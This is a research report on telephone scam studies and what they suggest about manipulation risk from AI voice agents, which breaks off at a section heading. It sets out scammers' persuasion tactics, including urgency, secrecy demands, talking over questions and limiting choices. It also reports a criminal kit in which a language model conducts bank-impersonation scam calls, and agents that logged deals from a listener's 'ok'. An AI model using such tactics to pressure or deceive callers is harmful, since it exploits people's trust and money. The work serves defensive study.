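# What telephone scam research reveals about manipulation risk from voice AI

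## How a phone call differs from text, and what would count as less deliberation

A phone scam, also called vishing (short for voice phishing) by security researchers, is a fraud in which a caller uses deception to get money, information or access. Phone scams are the longest-studied case of strangers using live speech to push people into harmful decisions. They are now relevant to artificial intelligence because AI systems called voice agents can hold a spoken conversation in real time, by phone or in an app. If live speech makes people think less before they act, voice agents have a means of influence that written chatbots lack. It is hard to tell whether speech itself has this effect, because a call differs from an email in several ways at once and any of them could be responsible.

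### The stages of a scam call

In autumn 2021, Yu, Mottola and colleagues tested how older people around Chicago would respond to a call from an invented agency, the "US Retirement Protection Task Force" (*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, 2023). The caller reported suspicious activity on a file connected to the person's Social Security and Medicare benefits, asked whether a requested change to the account was legitimate, and asked for personal information. The researchers modelled the call on the tactics of real fraudsters.

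Criminal callers go further. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes a caller who tells people that their Social Security number has been suspended and their bank account is next, then says they can keep their money safe by putting it on gift cards and reading out the codes.

Such a call often starts with a false name or number on the caller ID display (caller ID spoofing). The caller then claims to be someone such as a government officer or a bank employee, and supports this with formal details like a case number. Next, the caller raises an alarm or presents an opportunity, then makes a request. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues, 2023) found much the same order in 341 transcripts from scam baiters, people who knowingly play the victim and post the recordings on YouTube. Its statistical model, which looks for hidden steps in a sequence, identified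 a greeting, an explanation of the problem, instructions, and an attempt to get money. The scammers' side of these calls is genuine because they did not know they had an audience. But since the baiters were acting, we can learn little from the transcripts about how real targets would have reacted.

Callers try to keep the person on the line at every stage of the scam. The scammers in these transcripts talked over questions, ordered people not to interrupt, and offered a "quick resolution" that would lapse when the call ended. Some handed the person to a supposed supervisor once the scam had progressed far enough. The FTC warns that scammers may also tell people not to hang up, to stop them from checking the story. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) lists this separately in its six-part outline of vishing tactics as "evasion", which means cutting the victim off from family,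 bank or police. The benchmark is built on synthetic Chinese calls, so its outline is more useful than its figures for how often each tactic occurs.

Yu and colleagues also sent their claim about the benefits file by letter, and by email to participants with an address on record. A scammer can make contact, claim an identity, cause alarm and make a request in writing, but can't keep the person on the line that way.

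### What changes when the message is a call

In *Grounding in Communication*, an account of how people make sure they have understood each other, Clark and Brennan (1991) listed the properties that separate one medium from another. The telephone lacks one of these, reviewability. A reader can look at an email again, but a listener who half-noticed something odd about the agency's name has only a memory of it. Keeping spoken words in mind also takes effort. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated back the number the operator gave them more than 70% of the time to make sure they had it right. Someone busy copying down a case number presumably has less attention left for asking whether the case is real.

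The speaker also sets the pace of a phone call, because a listener who wants to pause has to interrupt, while a reader can stop in the middle of a sentence. This is true even when the speaker doesn't talk fast. In the Social Security calls that Wood and colleagues studied, the scammers averaged about 2.55 words a second, barely above the 2 to 2.5 that the researchers give as the normal range.

A caller also expects a prompt answer. Roberts, Torreira and Levinson (2015), in *The effects of processing and sequence organization*, measured 19,754 changes of speaker in American telephone conversations between strangers. The mean gap was 187 milliseconds and the median 168. A speaker needs over 600 milliseconds to prepare a single word, as Levinson and Torreira (2015) point out in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, so people must start planning a reply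 while the other person is still talking. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* calls this "a cognitively intensive form of double-tasking". If that is right, the target of a scam call is composing an answer when they should be absorbing the request. Applying the finding to scam calls is an inference, though, because the strangers in those recordings were only chatting about assigned topics.

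Silence on the phone also has drawbacks. Listeners tend to take a gap of 600 or 700 milliseconds after a question as a sign of an unwelcome answer. Clark and Brennan call this kind of drawback a "delay cost" and observe that email has none. A pause also gives the caller information. Roberts and colleagues note that a hesitant response to an offer may bring a better one before anyone has refused the first. People on the phone can ask for time by saying "um" or "hold on a minute", but they don't have to ask when they are answering a letter.

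A voice carries emotion and identity, and a listener can accept either in place of evidence. Hearing a frightened grandson, or a clone of his voice, gives a person a reason to act that no typed message quite matches. Wood and colleagues found that scammers used angry wording when they wanted no interruptions and friendly small talk close to the request for payment. Their emotion detector analysed only the transcripts, so it did not measure tone of voice. Voice can also help the listener, who may notice a wrong accent or a call centre in the background.

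Finally, most calls leave no written record to show anyone else. The FTC advises people to stop and tell someone they trust before doing anything. That person could read a letter themselves, but after a call they have to rely on the account of someone the caller has just frightened.

Each of these differences could reduce deliberation on its own, but text is not safe either. An email can threaten to close an account within the hour, and a typed chat can be live, with each side expecting an immediate reply. Clark and Brennan's comparison of media, reduced here to the features that matter most for scams, shows the overlap.

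| Medium | Voice | Quick reply expected | Words stay available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voicemail | Yes | No | Yes |
| Typed live chat | No | Yes | For a while |
| Email or letter | No | No | Yes |

A study that compares phone calls with emails changes every column of this table at once, so it cannot show which change caused a difference in results. Comparing voicemail with email comes much closer to isolating the effect of voice, and comparing live chat with email comes much closer to isolating the effect of live interaction. It is also unclear whether voice should increase or reduce deliberation. Clark and Brennan describe listening as generally easier than reading, except perhaps for complicated instructions and abstract arguments, so a listener might have attention to spare when a request is simple.

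### What counts as deliberation, and what counts as manipulation

Deliberation is stopping to weigh a request before acting on it. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they infer it from mistakes on reasoning problems, attempts to check a claim, questions to the caller, or delay. Yu and colleagues counted people as sceptical if they refused to cooperate, questioned the caller's intention, asked what the task force was, or would not allow recording or give information. This measure has the advantage of relying on what people did rather than what they later remembered, but it groups together responses that can involve different amounts of deliberation. Asking about the agency is a way of weighing the request, while refusing can be automatic, as with someone who turns away every unknown caller. The measure can also miss deliberation, because a person who asks nothing may have considered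 the matter and wrongly concluded that the call was genuine.

Compliance, meaning doing what the caller asks, is a separate measure from deliberation. If more people give up information by phone than by letter, the calls worked better, but that doesn't necessarily mean people deliberated less. Fewer people may have opened the letter, or they may have thought just as hard on the phone and found the human caller more credible. The medium effect is the difference between hearing and reading the same words, with everything else equal, and a compliance rate alone is not enough to determine it.

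*Vishing* (Triantafyllopoulos, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on phone scams, applies a psychological theory of persuasion called the elaboration likelihood model. In this model, people take the "central route" when they examine a message's content critically, and the "peripheral route" when they rely on shortcuts, such as how credible the speaker seems. Social engineers, who trick people into giving up access or money, mostly use the peripheral route. The survey also suggests that calls suit them because the attacker can adapt to each response and the victim has no time to stop and think.

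People can use mental shortcuts without being manipulated. Taking a doctor's word because she is a doctor, for example, is usually sensible. Persuasion by reasons leaves listeners free to reflect on what they hear and test it, while the manipulation used in scam calls works by preventing them from doing so. A rough check is to imagine that the listener pauses for ten minutes and calls the published number of the agency the caller claims to represent. If the listener would no longer be persuaded, the influence depended on a lack of reflection.

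The check can fail in both directions. A good lie can survive ten minutes of careful thought, because people can deliberate carefully using false information. Urgency can also be real, as when a bank's fraud team phones about a theft in progress. Honest callers and scammers tend to differ in how they respond to a request for time. A real bank employee can tell the customer to hang up and dial the number on the back of the card, but a scammer can't risk this because the customer would reach the real bank.

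### How voice agents work and how fast they reply

Freight Technologies, a company in Monterrey, Mexico, has a system that negotiates prices with truckers over WhatsApp. If half an hour passes without a deal, a voice agent phones the trucker and continues negotiating with the same target price and ceiling. This isn't fraudulent, but it shows that a firm can now move a conversation from text to voice when text has not produced a deal.

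Developers build voice agents in two main ways. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same company, compares them. In a chain, speech recognition turns the person's audio into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The delays from each step add up, and a separate component has to judge when the person has finished speaking. The other design is a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio. Some of these models are full-duplex, meaning they can listen while they speak. The design matters for manipulation because the language model in a basic chain receives only words, while a speech-to-speech model receives the sound itself and could in principle respond to a tremor or a hesitation.

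OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* reports that the model responds to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, with a minimum of 232, and describes this as similar to human response time. GPT-Live, its successor in ChatGPT's voice mode, came out on July 8, 2026, with a published response time of 0.8 seconds. GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that it passes harder questions to a separate reasoning model and keeps talking in the meantime.

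Listeners wait longer than the advertised response time. Popoca Moran and colleagues played the same recorded lines to three agents and timed the replies from the listener's side, without a telephone network in between. The median wait for a reply with content was about 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live, and 2.6 and 3.1 seconds for two chains built with common open-source tools. According to its own timestamps, GPT-Live began to answer after 0.8 seconds, as advertised, and most of the remaining wait was the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service. The figures from 2024 and 2026 probably measure different intervals, so they do not show that voice models have slowed down. Delays reported for research systems on benchmarks are much shorter; *DuplexSLA* (2026) reports about 0.30 seconds.

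A voice agent in late 2026 can keep people waiting more than ten times as long as another person would. This latency is a limited measure of pressure because it covers only the time the machine takes to reply after the human has spoken. People feel pressure to answer in the other gap, after the machine has made its request, and what matters then is whether they feel free to stay silent.

Some designs do interfere with that silence. Older voice models waited for quiet before replying, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* says they could mistake a brief pause for the end of a turn and interrupt, which might cut off someone who had stopped to think. Popoca Moran and colleagues found a related fault. When the recorded trucker said "ok" while the agent was speaking, as people do to show that they are listening, the agent then registered an agreement in 3 of 15 calls with one chain and 2 of 15 with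 the other. GPT-Live never did so. The numbers are tiny and the cause was clumsy engineering, but the agent recorded deals that a person might never have decided to make.

### Three questions for the evidence

To test whether voice itself matters, researchers have to give people the same words to hear or to read, with nobody waiting for a reply. Experiments comparing listening with reading do roughly this. To test whether live pressure matters, they have to keep the medium the same and vary the time allowed for an answer or how strongly the caller insists on one. Testing whether an AI speaker changes either effect requires the same script from a person and from a machine, along with a record of which one the listeners believed they were hearing. A synthetic voice that passes for human may affect people just as any caller does, but people who recognise the voice as a machine's might be freer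 to pause, interrupt or hang up, since there is nobody to offend.

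## Recorded scam calls, victims' accounts and fraud statistics

Recordings of real scam calls capture what criminals say when money is at stake, which a laboratory can only imitate. They show which tactics callers use, but not how much the voice contributed, because there is no comparison group that received the same pitch by letter. Victims' accounts and complaint statistics have the same limitation.

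### What analysts found in the recordings

Between 1995 and 2003, American investigators took over the phone lines of people who had repeatedly lost money to telemarketing fraud, posed as the victims and recorded the callers. AARP, an advocacy organisation for older Americans, obtained the tapes, and its researchers transcribed more than 300. In *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud*, Shadel and Pak (2007) coded 128 of the transcripts, up to 20 from each of seven kinds of scam. They drew their list of tactics from the work of psychologist Anthony Pratkanis, who had written about fraud with Shadel. Two coders practised until they agreed reliably on 13 tactics, then coded the transcripts individually.

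The researchers counted 1,112 uses of these tactics, nearly nine per call. The most common was "phantom fixation", tempting someone with a prize or profit they will never get, which callers used 249 times. They used scarcity 168 times, for example by saying that an investment would close on Friday, and source credibility, such as boasting of licences or famous business partners, 121 times. Fear and intimidation appeared only 42 times, 38 of them in calls selling protection against card fraud and identity theft.

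Jones, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks*, coded 86 phone scams from 68 articles and online videos. Two coders answered 34 yes-or-no questions about each call. The questions covered five principles of persuasion, and a single "yes" counted a principle as present. Authority appeared in 95% of the calls, social proof (the suggestion that other people are doing the same) in 91%, distraction in 90%, and liking or similarity in 76%. Distraction covered anything that narrows attention, including time pressure and strong emotion. The fifth principle, commitment and reciprocation, such as holding people to a promise or doing them a favour, appeared in 26%.

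The two studies seem to disagree about authority, which made up just 25 of Shadel and Pak's 1,112 tactics. Much of the gap comes from how they counted. Jones and colleagues accepted any claim to belong to a reputable institution, while Shadel and Pak required the caller to order the person about from a position of power and put credentials under source credibility. Jones and colleagues also counted calls, whereas Shadel and Pak counted every use of a tactic. The crimes differed too. Shadel and Pak's older tapes included many sweepstakes and lotteries, while only 8% of the later cases involved prizes or grants. A figure such as "95% of scam calls use authority" therefore depends heavily on the codebook.

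The result for social proof needs even more caution. Jones and colleagues mostly applied this code when callers stressed the benefits of complying, which many people would call an incentive. They contrast their 91% with earlier studies of phishing emails, where social proof was rare, and suggest that attackers persuade differently by phone. But a different team coded the emails, and because the definition of social proof was so broad, the difference may come from the coding. The same email studies found that authority, distraction and liking were the most common principles, so the calls and emails had much in common.

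Callers also created pressure by saying that the information they wanted was time-sensitive. They seldom claimed authority over the victim or said that they themselves were in a hurry. Jones and colleagues suspect that callers avoid behaviour that would sound odd coming from a stranger, because it could give the scam away.

Elisabeth Carter reached a similar view by a different method in *Confirm Not Command* (2023), which applies discourse analysis, a close reading of how people use language to get things done, to exchanges between phone fraudsters and their victims. She found that fraudsters gain compliance without causing alarm by establishing a relationship, grooming the victim, and creating an expectation that the victim will follow through. Because they copy the norms of ordinary conversation, the victim can't distinguish the exchange from a safe one, so Carter questions whether public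 advice on fraud is effective. Her findings complicate the idea that scam calls work by overwhelming people. A target who feels calm and well treated has no obvious reason to stop and think, but this may not be specific to voice, since a courteous letter could have the same effect.

None of these collections is a representative sample of scam calls. The callers on the undercover tapes believed they were phoning people who had already lost money, and the cases Jones and colleagues found were ones that somebody had thought worth publishing. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that a common tactic may be ineffective. Pratkanis and Horvitz (2002), in *A Laboratory Demonstration of the Fraudulent Telemarketers' 1-in-5 Prize Tactic*, tested one common tactic, making people believe they have won a valuable prize before asking them for something. It increased compliance fivefold across two laboratory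 experiments. This is good evidence that the tactic works, but it doesn't show that the tactic depends on voice, since a letter can also promise a prize.

### How a call builds from turn to turn

Many callers on the undercover tapes claimed that the person had already agreed to something. Travel sellers mentioned a request form that the person had supposedly filled in, and a lottery caller insisted that the person had signed up the month before. When one customer tried to back out of buying a coin, the seller replied, "You ordered it. You said yes." Someone who remembers an earlier call poorly may accept the caller's version of it, whereas someone who receives a letter about an earlier order can ask to see the order.

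Another coin seller asked whether the customer wanted one coin for $395 or two for $790. Shadel and Pak call this limiting choices, because the question leaves out the option of buying nothing. An order form with two boxes does the same, but on the phone the customer is expected to answer immediately, and saying "neither" means refusing someone who is waiting.

Callers also answered doubts before anyone had raised them. One said that a verification department would phone to check the address so that the cheque wouldn't get lost, and that the company would shred all the card details afterwards. A brochure's writer can do this for doubts they foresee, but a caller can also respond to unexpected ones.

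Scam callers need to know something about a person to respond well to them. They asked about savings, family and churchgoing, and a skilled caller can learn intimate details of someone's life in less than five minutes, according to a Sun Journal article on Pratkanis and Shadel's work. In some fraud operations, one caller filled in a questionnaire and a second used it to make a personalised pitch. Conversation is a quick way to collect such information, but a criminal who already has it could use it just as well in a personalised email.

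Some callers told people to keep the calls secret, which made it less likely that an outsider would challenge the story. One claimed that the person on the phone was "under oath" because of a criminal investigation and could not discuss the case with anybody. Another said that winners should keep quiet because other people would be jealous. A letter could give either instruction, but its writer could not keep the reader busy afterward.

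Dark Reading's *Don't Answer the Phone* (2024) describes how its reporter encountered most of these tactics in a single day. First came a recorded message about an arrest warrant. A man posing as a Portuguese police officer then gave a badge number and a case number, talking too fast for the reporter to interrupt. He headed off the obvious objection by saying he knew the reporter was innocent, then passed the call to a woman who supposedly worked for the International Court of Justice. She said the authorities would seize the reporter's bank accounts in 45 minutes and offered to move the money somewhere safe.

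The reporter kept asking for time to think, but the woman said there was none. The reporter twice asked for proof of her identity. Both times, she told the reporter to hang up, and an accomplice called back from what appeared to be the court's real number. She grew louder as the questions continued, and her threats eventually made the reporter cry. She also warned the reporter not to tell anyone, saying that friends might be involved in the crime. The reporter stopped texting a partner, who later said he would have advised hanging up immediately. The call lasted more than three hours. The reporter transferred nearly €5,000, and the bank recovered all but €1,000.

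The reporter might well have counted as sceptical by the measure Yu and colleagues used in Chicago, having questioned the caller and asked for proof. But the scammers supplied the answers, so the questions didn't prevent the loss. Hanging up didn't help either, because the reporter waited for a call instead of looking up the court's number. Pausing protects people only if they use the time to contact someone the caller doesn't control.

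The table below separates what a letter can do from what a live exchange adds. The sorting is a judgement based on how each tactic works, since the coding studies didn't test it.

| Tactic | Would it work in a letter? | What a live exchange adds |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of a prize or profit | Yes | Little |
| False title or credentials | Yes | Answers to follow-up questions |
| Deadline | Yes | A refusal each time the person asks to wait |
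| Small agreements | Partly | A spoken "yes" to cite a moment later |
| Secrecy | Yes | Less opportunity to tell anyone |
| Answering doubts | Only those the writer foresaw | A reply to the actual doubt |
| Talking over questions, forbidding the person to hang up | No | The whole tactic |

Most of what the last column describes depends on a quick reply and doesn't require a voice. A scammer in a live typed chat could also refuse requests for time and answer each doubt as it came up. Talking over someone does require a voice, because two people can type at once but can't easily speak at once. A typed threat also lacks the raised voice that the reporter described, though we can't tell from one account how much the shouting mattered.

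### What victims report

Fraudsters and victims both say that victims stop thinking normally. Victims often tell the police that they don't know what they were thinking. Several con artists have called this state "the ether". One of them, whom Shadel and Pak interviewed under the name Billy, said it could last from three minutes to three years, and advised prolonging it by calling repeatedly with new pitches. Billy had an obvious interest in sounding powerful. But if he was even roughly right about the longer cases, the need to answer within a fraction of a second can't be the main cause of the state, because those victims had days or weeks between calls to think.

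*A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022), an AARP survey, is the largest attempt to find out what sets victims apart. The researchers screened more than 9,000 American adults about 26 common scams, and 15% said they had lost money to one in the past year. They then questioned 3,280 people in more detail, including 1,085 who had lost money. Victims reported 4.0 stressful life events on average, compared with 1.9 for non-victims. They also reported stronger emotional arousal during the encounter and less support from their families.

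One explanation is that stress and strong emotion leave people with less attention for judging a request. Shadel and Pak propose something similar, and it would fit phone calls well, but the survey can't establish it. Victims had also encountered 58% more scams than non-victims, so they had more chances to lose money even if they judged each one just as well. Some of their stress and distance from family may have come after the loss. Since the 26 scams weren't all phone scams, the averages also can't show whether emotion does more harm on a call than in writing.

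Memory also makes people's accounts of scam calls less reliable. People who have lost money now know the call was a scam, and may remember feeling more panic, or noticing more warning signs, than they did at the time. The reporter in Portugal wrote of recognising "logically" that the officer's story was full of holes, but that thought may have been less clear during the call. People who hung up after ten seconds have less reason to remember the call at all. Laboratory experiments on arousal avoid this problem by creating the emotion and then measuring what people decide.

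Many victims also don't say in surveys that they were defrauded. When Shadel and Pak surveyed people already known to have lost money, only 10% to 20% of investment victims acknowledged it when asked a simple question, according to a summary by the Stanford Center on Longevity. Among lottery victims, the figure was between 14% and 56%, depending on the wording. In a later survey that asked investment victims increasingly specific questions, 62% acknowledged the fraud. A survey that relies on people to identify themselves as victims will therefore put some victims in the comparison group, and the victims it does find may be unusually willing to talk about what happened.

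Even so, surveys of known victims cast doubt on the idea that people fall for fraud simply because they fail to deliberate. In a 2003 AARP survey that Shadel and Pak describe, 92% of investment fraud victims disagreed that they avoid situations requiring a lot of thinking, compared with 72% of the general population. Victims were also more likely to say that they interrupted unknown callers (91% against 79%), but only 17% said they immediately hung up on telemarketers, compared with 40% of the general population. Shadel and Pak's own survey found that investment victims knew more about basic finance than non-victims. These victims may have thought about the offers at length, using information that the seller gave them.

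Lottery victims were about as likely to hang up as anyone else (37%), less likely to interrupt, and more inclined to believe that life is a matter of luck. They differed enough from the other group of victims that an average of the two would describe neither, and any single account of how phone scams affect thinking has to explain that difference.

### What complaint figures show about phone calls

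The FTC collects American fraud complaints in a database called the Consumer Sentinel Network. The FTC's *2024 Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book* (2025) describes these as unverified consumer reports, not a survey. The agency received 6.5 million reports of all kinds in 2024. Other organisations that collect complaints include the Better Business Bureau (BBB, 2026), a non-profit with an online scam tracker, and Fraud.org, which published its 2025 figures in *New Report*. The security association ASIS International has reported on a 2025 survey that asked people where a scam or attack began. These sources differ on how important the phone is.

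| Source and year | Commonest contact method | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2023 | Email | 20% of reports |
| FTC, 2024 | Email | Second |
| FTC, 2025 | Text message | Behind text messages |
| BBB, 2025 | Phone call | First |
| Fraud.org, 2025 | Internet platforms other than email (48%) | 26%, second |
| Survey reported by ASIS International, 2025 | Text or messaging app (30%) | 11%, fourth |

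The 2024 ranking is from the FTC. The 2025 entry comes from an official's testimony, reported in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, which also put social media first for total losses. Text messages may have overtaken calls because criminals send more of them, because people report them more readily, or both. The ranking does not measure how persuasive either medium is.

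Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues cite the FTC's 2023 figures for phone scam losses, a total of $850 million and a median of $1,480. They also write that 90% of the phone attempts ended in a financial loss, which is probably a mistake. According to Quartz (2026), roughly one million people reported an imposter scam in 2025, and about four in five of them had lost nothing. In an imposter scam, the criminal poses as a bank, a government agency or another trusted party, by phone or by other means. Among those who did lose money, the median loss was $700. In the BBB's reports for the same year, which cover scams of all kinds, 39.8% involved a loss and the median loss was only $93. Loss figures can evidently vary widely depending on which scams and which people a dataset includes.

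Callers choose their targets, so a high median loss to phone scams doesn't show that the phone makes people careless with larger sums. In 2025, people aged 80 and over were the only age group that lost more to scams starting with a phone call than to those starting on social media, according to ABC15's *Social media scams cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025, FTC data show*. Older people may have more savings to lose, and criminals may phone them because they still answer. If so, the median phone loss would be higher even if the same people would have lost just as much by email.

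The type of scam also affects how much people lose. The FTC (2026) describes imposters who send a fake security alert and then persuade people to move their money to "protect" it, with losses often limited only by the funds available. A fake online shop usually takes only the price of the goods. If criminals use the phone more for imposter scams and websites more for fake shops, phone losses will be larger because the criminals asked for more money.

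Someone who has lost $20,000 has a stronger reason to file a report than someone who has lost $20, and this tendency may differ between calls, texts and online purchases. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official acknowledges that reported losses are only a fraction of the real total. The median loss covers only people who filed reports, so a high median for phone scams could mean that victims of small ones did not report them.

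The category "phone call" is imprecise because these statistics mostly record how a scam began. If a text message about a suspicious payment leads to a long conversation with a fake bank employee, the loss may be counted under text messages. In 21% of the cases that Jones and colleagues coded, the victim had phoned the attacker. Some of the money people lose while talking to a scammer is therefore probably missing from the phone totals, so the figures could understate the role of live conversation as easily as overstate it.

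In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI that they had lost $2.1 billion to fake technical or customer support and $797.9 million to people posing as government officials. Both crimes often involve phone calls, but the FBI's main breakdown is by type of crime, so it doesn't show how much was lost through calls rather than emails, texts or pop-up warnings.

### Attacks on companies, and the first AI callers

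Criminals also phone employees to get into company systems. Rowe (2026), in *Voice-Based Phishing Sees a "Significant Surge"*, reports figures from Mandiant, the Google unit that investigates network break-ins. In 2025, attackers got in through voice phishing in 11% of intrusions, email phishing in 6% and software vulnerabilities in 32%. Some callers targeted IT help desks, hoping to get around the extra login checks on company accounts.

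These percentages cover only successful break-ins. If attackers made a thousand calls and sent a million emails, voice would be far more effective per attempt, but Mandiant's percentages don't include the number of calls or emails. Even a higher success rate wouldn't show that voice reduces deliberation. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues note that automated filters can stop phishing emails, while calls have no comparable protection. Attackers might switch to the phone simply because calls get through. Help desk staff are also an unusual group to generalise from, since their job is to solve problems for people who phone them.

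Rowe's article refers to "AI-powered voice phishing", but none of the Mandiant passages it quotes mentions AI. The clearest evidence so far of criminals using AI callers comes from the security company Group-IB, which examined a phishing kit called Balonx. According to the findings quoted in KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026), a language model conducts the whole conversation in the synthetic voice of a bank representative named Carolina, adapting each reply to what the victim has just said. A human operator can watch and intervene if the AI has difficulties. The kit was targeting people in Mexico, and Group-IB expects the method to spread.

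This is a change from the recorded message that began the call in Portugal. A recording can frighten a victim, but until now criminals have needed a person to answer the victim's doubts. Group-IB says that one operator could run hundreds of AI calls at once. Even if the AI were less persuasive than a human caller, the calls could still be profitable if each one costs little.

Group-IB also says most victims could not distinguish the AI from a human call-centre worker. KnowBe4's article includes no test to support this, and both companies sell protection against such attacks. Voice agents in 2026 still tend to pause longer than people before replying, though a victim who expects a call centre may blame the delay on a slow computer or a bad line.

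Complaint data offer little help in judging how common AI callers are. The FBI's report for 2025, its first with a section on AI, counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That total includes scams that used written messages. Scams in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble accounted for just over $5 million of it, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The real figure could be much higher, because victims who believe the voice was human have no reason to mention AI. But some victims may blame AI for a human impersonator's voice.

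The criminals may have better data. The Balonx control panel displays success rates and average call duration, and Group-IB found campaigns against several banks. An operator with those numbers could compare two scripts over thousands of calls and keep the one that brought in more money.

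## Field experiments that phoned people without telling them when

Researchers have also compared scam scripts by phoning people, though on a smaller scale than criminals do and without taking anyone's money. In two of the three main experiments, the people who answered didn't know the call was part of a study. In the third, they had agreed to receive a scam call within the next three months. Unlike surveys of victims, these experiments record what people did at the time, including those who hung up. But the researchers never sent the same words in writing to a comparable group, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of voice.

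### Recorded scams on 3,000 office phones

For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) used an autodialler to ring 3,000 staff and faculty at Arizona State University on their office phones during one working week in March 2017. They divided the numbers at random into ten groups of 300 and gave each group a different scam, drawing on more than 150 real examples.

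Every call was a recording. In the basic version, a synthetic male voice with an American accent claimed that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, was filing a lawsuit against the listener. The phone displayed a number with a Washington, DC area code. If the listener pressed 1 to speak to an agent, the recording asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. Other versions changed the area code, the voice or the story. In three of them, the voice claimed to be calling from the university's "W-2 administration office", named after a tax form, which either needed new tax details before the next payday or had a bonus to pay. The researchers invented this office because the real human resources department objected to the use of its name.

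In total, 256 people pressed 1 and 148 entered at least one digit. The system then revealed the study and asked whether the scam had convinced them. Because some people had entered false digits, Tu and colleagues subtracted the 37 who said it had not convinced them and called the other 111, or 3.7% of everyone they phoned, "possibly tricked".

| Version | Entered a digit | Possibly tricked |
|---|---|---|
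| IRS lawsuit, basic version | 6 | 2 (0.7%) |
| IRS lawsuit, toll-free number | 15 | 12 (4.0%) |
| IRS lawsuit, local area code | 8 | 6 (2.0%) |
| IRS lawsuit, synthetic female voice | 13 | 10 (3.3%) |
| IRS lawsuit, human voice, American accent | 8 | 6 (2.0%) |
| IRS lawsuit, human voice, Indian accent | 9 | 3 (1.0%) |
| IRS refund | 2 | 1 (0.3%) |
| Workplace payroll | 30 | 21 (7.0%) |
| Workplace payroll, caller's name displayed | 35 | 31 (10.3%) |
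| Workplace bonus | 22 | 18 (6.0%) |

The workplace story made the largest difference. Without a caller's name on the display, the payroll and bonus calls possibly tricked 39 of 600 people, compared with 3 of 600 for the basic IRS lawsuit and refund calls. Part of that gap may come from the area code, which was local for the workplace calls and Washington's for those IRS calls. A fairer comparison is between the payroll call and the IRS lawsuit call from a local number, which possibly tricked 7% and 2% of the people called. The story still seems to matter, but its effect looks smaller than thirteenfold.

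Only about half of those who entered digits answered the survey question, and 44 people left a spoken reason. Those who believed the workplace calls said that they wanted to be paid, that they trusted the work phone, or that the caller had asked for only four digits. People who didn't believe a call mostly said that the IRS or the university would never phone about such a thing. Two people distrusted the payroll call because they thought a real payroll office would have asked for the complete number. They had thought about the request, but the same reasoning might have led them to give the complete number to a scammer who asked for it.

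People complied without a human caller, so live conversation isn't necessary for compliance. Nobody answered the listeners' doubts, repeated the request or objected when they hung up. The recordings did create time pressure by demanding immediate action. But 112 people who had missed the original call phoned back at a time they chose and went through the same recorded steps. The published totals don't show how many of them entered digits, which would have hinted at whether having time to think protected them.

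No group received a live call, so the experiment can't show whether live conversation makes a difference. It also provides little evidence about which voices work best. The human voice possibly tricked six people and the synthetic voice possibly tricked two, but Tu and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference. With so few successes, they could have detected only a large effect. A 2017 speech synthesiser was good enough for the most successful version.

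Within five hours, the university's journalism school had emailed a warning to its staff and the telephone office had begun blocking some of the calls. Complaints then halted the study for about 12 hours. All ten versions ran at the same time, so the interruptions shouldn't have favoured one over another. But warnings between colleagues may have lowered the overall rate.

Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, later used the same calling service to call 72 volunteers, half of them legally blind, on their own phones the day before an interview about unwanted communication. Only two pressed 1, both after hearing a spoken warning that the call was likely a scam. One did so by accident and the other to waste the scammer's time. None of the 24 people whose call carried no warning pressed 1, but only seven of them picked up and listened.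 The others declined the call or let it go to voicemail. With so few listeners, this is weak evidence that people have become immune to recorded scams.

### What the caller ID display changed

Tu and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that displaying the name "W-2 Administration" helped, although they call caller ID spoofing "an incredibly effective feature in telephone scams". The rate was 10.3% with the name and 7.0% without it. A gap at least that large would turn up about 15% of the time even if the name had no effect (p = 0.147).

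The evidence that the area code matters is somewhat stronger. Calls from a toll-free number possibly tricked 4.0% of recipients, against 0.7% for calls from the Washington number. This difference passed the researchers' correction for testing seven hypotheses, but only because they subtracted people who later said they were unconvinced. If we count everyone who entered a digit, the figures are 15 of 300 and 6 of 300, and the difference no longer passes.

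The experiment may also understate what real spoofing can do. The researchers used their own numbers instead of copying one that people knew, and the university's telephone department added the name to its directory for one of them. Office phones also added the prefix 91 to every outside call. A criminal who displayed the real payroll office's extension might fool more people.

The effect on whether people answer is much clearer. Sherman, Bowers and colleagues (2020), in *Are You Going to Answer That?*, showed 34 people a series of mock incoming calls and told them to respond as they would in real life. With an ordinary call screen, participants accepted every call from two contacts they had entered themselves, but only 35% of calls from unknown numbers. When the screen carried one design of spam warning, they accepted 65% of calls from the known contacts and 5% of calls from unknown numbers.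 Participants had nothing at stake and never spoke to a caller, so the study measured whether they answered, not whether they would comply.

Honest callers may also benefit from displaying a familiar name. In *Who's calling?*, Callegaro, McCutcheon and Ludwig (2010) randomly varied the name displayed on Gallup's survey calls and found initial evidence that the name makes the survey seem legitimate. Spoofing most likely works by getting more people to pick up and start listening. It is unproven whether it also makes them less critical during the conversation.

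### Live callers with fixed scripts

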